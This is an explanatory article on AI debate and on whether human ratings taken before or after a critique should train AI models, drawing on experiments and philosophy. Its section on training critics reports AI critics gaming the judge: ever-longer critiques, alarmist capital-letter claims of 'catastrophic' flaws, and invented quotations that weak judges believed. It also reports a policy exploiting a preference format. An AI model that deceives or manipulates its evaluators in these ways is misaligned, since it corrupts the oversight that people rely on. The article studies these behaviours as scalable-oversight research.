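Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate in the debates to a quarter of its usual value and trained the solver on only half of each batch. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. A run without a critic but with equally slow training would show how much this matters.

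Kenton and colleagues also had the judge pick the better of two solutions, which is the usual format for preference ratings. The policy learned to exploit this format faster than it exploited verdicts on a single solution, because the judge's choice depended partly on things other than correctness.

### The critic also learned to exploit the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

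Even with the limit, the critic's arguments weren't always sound. It often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer and accept that it may lie, since only the solver's first answer has to be correct and aligned. But they admit that its use of capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws looked more like an attempt to exploit the judge.

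A weaker judge was easier to mislead. When the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge's verdicts more reliable. With this reply, the policy trained by the weaker judge came close to the accuracy the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. This resembles the COVID-19 experiment, in which people abandoned fewer right answers when a second adviser defended those answers.

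### Why was it hard to convince the judge of the truth?

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better if they rewarded it for honesty. They stopped training the solver and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. One version rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, which it learned to do reasonably well. The other rewarded it only for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

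The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give useful feedback or too stubborn to change its initial assessment, but they leave the cause to future work. The judge didn't give a verdict before reading the critique, so "stubborn" would mean that the critique rarely changed the verdict the judge would have given without it.

Noise in the judge's verdicts could be a serious obstacle to training the critic. Suppose a better critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 70%. With eight verdicts per critique, as in the main experiment, chance typically shifts the share of correct verdicts by about 17 points, so the worse critique would often score higher in a single comparison. The critic could still learn from many examples, but slowly. A judge that ignores critiques would be a worse problem, because its verdicts would give the critic nothing to learn from.

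Researchers could tell a noisy judge from a stubborn one by collecting more verdicts on the same solutions, with and without critiques. If the judge is noisy, its verdicts will split even without a critique, and averaging over 80 verdicts instead of eight should help the critic learn faster. If it is stubborn, its verdicts will be nearly unanimous and will barely change after a sound critique, however many the researchers collect.

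The task may also explain some of the difficulty. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. That answer could still be right even if a critic exposed a real gap in the reasoning, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. A critique of Answer A's explanation of boiling would be easier to act on, because the explanation is part of what Ines is rating.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

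Some judges do not benefit from a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In some conditions, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

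The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages how well the judge identified right and wrong solutions. The last two columns cover only correct verdicts and show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what the other models had written.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
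|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges improved significantly, although the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Their rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they didn't reject many more right ones. The last two judges didn't benefit. They checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it.

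Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. But in each of their five pairs, either both conditions held or neither did, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. For the last two judges, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, so even careful checking might not have helped them.

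It also leaves some doubt about whether the successful judges reached their own verdicts. Their scores ended up within three points of their critics' scores, as would happen if they had simply copied the critics' verdicts. Their written calculations suggest they did more than copy, but a model can write out a calculation and still go along with the critic.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. The three judges that benefited gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found that letting the solver reply helped. The results probably differ because their critic had learned to win by misleading a weak judge, which gave the solver false claims to correct. The critics in the other experiment were not trained this way, and their mistakes were mostly approvals of bad solutions.

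### What a judge needs

A judge that copies its critic can appear to benefit from critiques. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone and its critic is right 80%. If the judge adopts every verdict of the critic, it also reaches 80% and will seem highly selective. But if the critic then earns reward for every rejection, it may learn to object to every solution. The judge would reject right and wrong solutions alike, and the solver would learn nothing from its reward.

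To keep giving a useful reward, the judge has to check the critic's claims against something the critic doesn't control, such as the judge's own calculation, the result of running a program or the text of a source. In the fact-checking experiment with people, quotes and search results also worked better than the AI's verdict. Judges also do better when they reason before answering. On the RewardBench tests, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small models that did so were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those that didn't, while using less than twice the computation.

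Developers can test for this before training, using solutions with planted faults and both sound and unsound critiques. They should start a new conversation for each verdict, because Kumaran and colleagues showed how much a visible first answer changes the result. They would also need to repeat the test during training with critiques from the latest version of the critic, since a judge that resists an untrained critic may give way to one trained against it.

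Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it substantially harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective tasks, where it cannot check an answer by calculation. Its verdict may then depend mostly on how forcefully the critic argues.

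## Which rating should count for training, the first or the one after argument?

The later rating is better for training when a critique gives the rater a relevant fact that she can check. On matters of taste, the first rating is usually better. On a disputed moral question, neither is better until the rater has heard more than one side. A developer who wants one rule for a whole dataset also has to know how often the critic attacks good answers, because that can determine whether the later ratings are more accurate than the first.

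### The case for the later rating

Ines wanted a correct explanation. Once she learns that Answer A is wrong about boiling, a developer who trains on her first choice is no longer giving her that.

Philosophers have built theories of what is good for a person on this idea. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, and rational otherwise. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that only the facts may influence the desire, so Brandt ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings. The critique about air pressure would pass this test. A critique that called Answer A "an embarrassing blunder, as any physicist knows" would fail it, although its conclusion is true.

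Peter Railton holds that something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would want the actual you to desire it (as summarised in Zhuang, 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*). A rater who has just read a long critique about thermodynamics may now prefer an answer with equations, but the user is a cook who hasn't read it. A developer could adapt Railton's test by asking the rater which answer she would want the cook to get.

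In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their moral judgements and general principles to each other, in light of the arguments, until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls held that people making their initial judgements should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the result. A rater who hasn't noticed a serious error doesn't meet the first condition. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as open to revision.

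Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, applied this idea to AI. They suggest that asking people whether they prefer A or B may give less accurate results than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. They consider defining alignment by the answers people would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases. But they doubt that this is well defined for real people, because removing the errors from people's moral judgements may not leave a rational core.

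A formula from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, shows what the later rating adds. Let H be 1 if the judge approves of an answer and 0 if she doesn't. Training on first ratings looks for an answer x to question q that the judge approves:

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

With a critic, training looks for an answer that she approves whatever critique y she reads:

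there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

The second condition requires a favourable rating to persist against every possible critique. This screens out answers with hidden faults, because some critique would expose them. But it works only with a suitable judge. If she ignores critiques, her rating H is the same for every critique y, and the critic adds nothing. If a clever critic can persuade her to reject any answer, no answer passes.

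Irving and colleagues' hopes depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can settle. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The 74.4% is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%, since the judge had ten digits to choose from in both cases. However, the players could not fake pixels the way a critic can invent a quotation.

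### The case for the first rating

The later rating may reflect how persuasive the critic is. In the COVID-19 experiment, an AI adviser arguing for the wrong side talked people out of half their right answers. First ratings also reward persuasion, as supporters of the later rating can point out, because a policy learns to make a good impression. But adding a second persuader doesn't correct for the first one's influence unless the rater can tell which of them is right.

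The danger grows if the developer trains the critic to change ratings. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that makes a good judge better but leads a judge with strong biases to reward debaters who exploit them. They suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability, but they don't know whether most people are above it. Their remedy is an opponent who exposes misleading claims, but that opponent also has to know what the judge is thinking. In one of their informal debates about computer science, a lay judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't realised. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

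The argument also has no obvious stopping point. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and another recommends Bali. Bali is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. Then the judge hears that her passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska, and then that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which favours Bali again. A rating taken after one critique would have recorded Alaska. Irving and colleagues propose continuing until one side no longer believes it can change the judge's mind.

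That answer assumes the honest side always has enough computation to make its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that in the original theory, the honest side could need an exponential amount of computation, which quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. They designed forms of debate in which the honest side needs far less (a polynomial amount), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more, but a single critique with no reply doesn't offer this protection.

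A rating doesn't gain authority just by surviving argument. Sennett objects that under Brandt's definition, an alcoholic who has lost his job and family and still can't stop drinking has a rational desire to drink, because the facts don't eliminate it. Brandt accepted that desires too deeply learned to change would count as rational. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts don't affect. Many ratings that argument doesn't change may belong in this category. Sennett also objects that Brandt considers only how a person responds to the facts, not whether the response fits them. Measuring selectivity partly addresses the same problem with ratings.

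Finally, users don't read a critique with each answer, so the first rating is closer to their own reaction. But an error can still affect them when no critique points it out. A cook who believes Answer A will have a false idea about boiling water. If an answer's only fault is a slightly stiff tone, though, it may have no effect beyond how it feels to read.

Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium disagree about how much weight first judgements deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Catherine Elgin's moderate view that such judgements have a presumption in their favour and "are not to be given up without reason". On this view, the first rating would count for training unless somebody can show that the critique was sound.

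### Changing the choice but not the preference

The case for the later rating is strongest if a critique changes what people choose without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a change in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, though with a simple game instead of chatbot answers. They wanted people to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they choose.

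Participants learned to score a delivery vehicle on a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained a point for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In three moves it can drive straight towards the goal, scoring −3 and ending two moves away, or make a detour for a coin, scoring −2 and ending six moves away. The best possible final score is then 45 for the direct route and 42 for the detour. Someone who judges by points so far ("partial return") prefers the detour, while someone who judges by how far each route falls short of the best play ("regret") prefers the direct one.

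The researchers tried three ways to make people use one of these standards:

- They displayed the relevant number beside each route, with about 40 people per group. This worked for both standards.
- They taught people to calculate it, with ten people per group. This also worked for both, but when people moved to a new game, only the training in points so far carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.
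- They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making, with nine people per group. The effect was small, and statistically significant only for immediate outcomes.

When people's choices fitted the algorithm's assumption better, it usually learned a reward function that led to better driving. But people trained to judge by the points scored so far did so more consistently, and the algorithm still learned less from their choices than from those of untrained people.

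Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that none of the interventions changed people's underlying preferences. Everyone had learned the same scoring beforehand, and the interventions concerned how to use it to make a choice, not how much a coin is worth. They also report that the results don't fit the alternative explanation that people had learned the scoring better.

Their argument is convincing for a game in which the researchers supplied the values. Ines has her own values, and nobody can check whether a critique changed them. Still, it is useful to distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in values. The critique about boiling changes her belief about A but not her wish for a correct explanation. If a critic persuaded her that friendly answers are childish, what she wants from an answer would change, and it is much less clear that a developer should prefer her new wish.

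They also suggest collecting separate datasets for different standards, because each contains information the other lacks. For example, ratings of results show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and ratings of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Ratings from before and after argument might complement each other similarly, if the developer labels which is which.

### A factual error, a moral question and a matter of style

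For the error about boiling, the later rating is the better one to use, because the critique is directly relevant to what Ines wanted and she can check it against a textbook. A developer who has already established that A is wrong can use her rating to decide how much the error matters compared with B's curtness. If she can't check the critique, her change of mind may only be deference, and the developer should find out whether the critique is right before using either rating.

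Choosing which rating should count is harder for moral questions. Suppose a man promised his dying father that he would never sell the family house, but he can no longer afford it. One answer tells him to keep his promise, and another tells him he may sell. A rater prefers the first answer until she reads that no loving father would want his son in debt. She might have switched back if she had then read that the dead can't release anyone from a promise.

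Her rating after one critique therefore has little more authority than her first. Rawls's method would have her consider the arguments on all sides, which he doubted anyone could finish doing. A practical substitute is to show raters arguments for both answers in random order. If 65% favour selling when the argument for it comes last, but only 45% when it comes first, much of the result depends on the order. The developer then shouldn't treat either figure as a settled view.

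A rater who keeps the same rating after hearing an argument may also be reasonable, since people can use a firm moral conviction to judge an argument as well as use an argument to judge a conviction. Irving and colleagues admit that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether people would give up moral sentiments that are wrong, and propose testing this on subjects where people answering alone tend to be biased.

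Some raters may have had no view about such promises until someone asked, so a critique can't reveal what they already wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues think such constructed preferences can still be useful. A person who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a developer can defend training on that preference.

Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to remain however much people reflect. In such cases, they want an AI to recognise the disagreement and either act in a way that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the matter to people. For the man with the house, the AI might explain both considerations and let him decide. A reward model trained to favour whichever side won 52% of the ratings would push the policy away from that kind of answer.

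For questions of style, the first rating should usually count. If Ines likes a joke at the start of an answer, a critic who says that jokes are unprofessional hasn't told her anything new about the joke. The later rating is better when the critique contains a practical fact, such as that a blind user's screen reader can't handle the layout. The first rating can also mislead if the style becomes tiresome with repetition, as a joke before every answer may. But Ines would learn this by using the chatbot for a week, and a rating taken then would be worth more than one taken after an argument.

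### Five rules for collecting ratings

Most datasets mix these kinds of item, so developers need a rule that works reasonably well overall. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, and 80% of them favour the better answer. A model then writes a critique of every favoured answer. The critique is sound if the rater favoured the worse answer and unsound if the rater favoured the better one. As in the earlier invented example, raters change their rating after 40% of sound critiques and 25% of unsound ones. The table ignores the cost of writing critiques.

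| Rule | Ratings needed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first rating | 10,000 | $5,000 | Mistakes that a critique would have corrected stay in the data |
| Replace it with the later one | 20,000 | $10,000 | Bad critiques spoil good ratings |
| Record both and train on the difference | 20,000 | $10,000 | The model learns what persuades people, or the developer weights the ratings badly |
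| Show critiques of both answers before a single rating | 10,000 slower ones | $5,000–10,000 | The better-written critique wins |
| Send revised items to a second rater | 22,800 | $11,400 | The second rater falls for the same critique |

In this example, replacing the ratings does harm. Raters correct 800 of their 2,000 mistakes but abandon 2,000 of their 8,000 right choices, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, even though selectivity is 15 points. In general, replacement improves accuracy only if:

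(1 − p) × s > p × f × u

Here p is the share of first ratings that are right, s and u are the revision rates after sound and unsound critiques, and f is the share of better answers that the critic attacks. The left side is the share of ratings that raters change from wrong to right, and the right side is the share that they change from right to wrong. With the numbers above, the critic would have to refrain from attacking more than 60% of the better answers for corrections to outnumber new errors. A critic that offers no critique when it finds no real fault could therefore do more for accuracy than more discerning raters.

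Recording both ratings costs no more than replacing them, since the developer has already paid for the first. It also lets the developer choose how far to move the reward gap between the two answers:

gap used = first gap + w × (later gap − first gap)

With w = 0 only the first rating counts, and with w = 1 only the later one. Weighting the two equally can leave a flawed answer ahead even after a critique has turned most raters against it. If the critique cuts support for the answer from 80% to 40%, the gap in log-odds moves from 1.39 to −0.41. At w = 0.5 the gap is still 0.49, and w has to exceed 0.77 to reverse the order. A developer could set w near one for checkable facts and near zero for style, but someone would have to sort the items, and the developer would also need a re-rating baseline.

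Showing raters critiques of both answers at the start is the easiest way to let them hear an argument. It suits moral questions best. The critiques should match in style and appear in random order. Raters may, however, compare the critiques instead of the answers.

A second rater is useful only if she judges the revised items more accurately than the first rater, who was right on 2,000 of the 2,800 in the example, or 71%. If she gets 80% right, overall accuracy rises to 82.4%, a gain of 2.4 points for more than twice the original cost. As in the fact-checking experiment, quotations from sources would probably help her more than the critic's verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest using a majority vote of several judges to counter belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. But majority voting also makes a shared mistake more likely to decide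 the rating.

A developer with little money could keep the first rating for most answers and use the rating after argument only for answers that make checkable claims. If those are a fifth of the data, rating them again costs $1,000. The critic would need to be reliable only on questions where someone can detect its mistakes.
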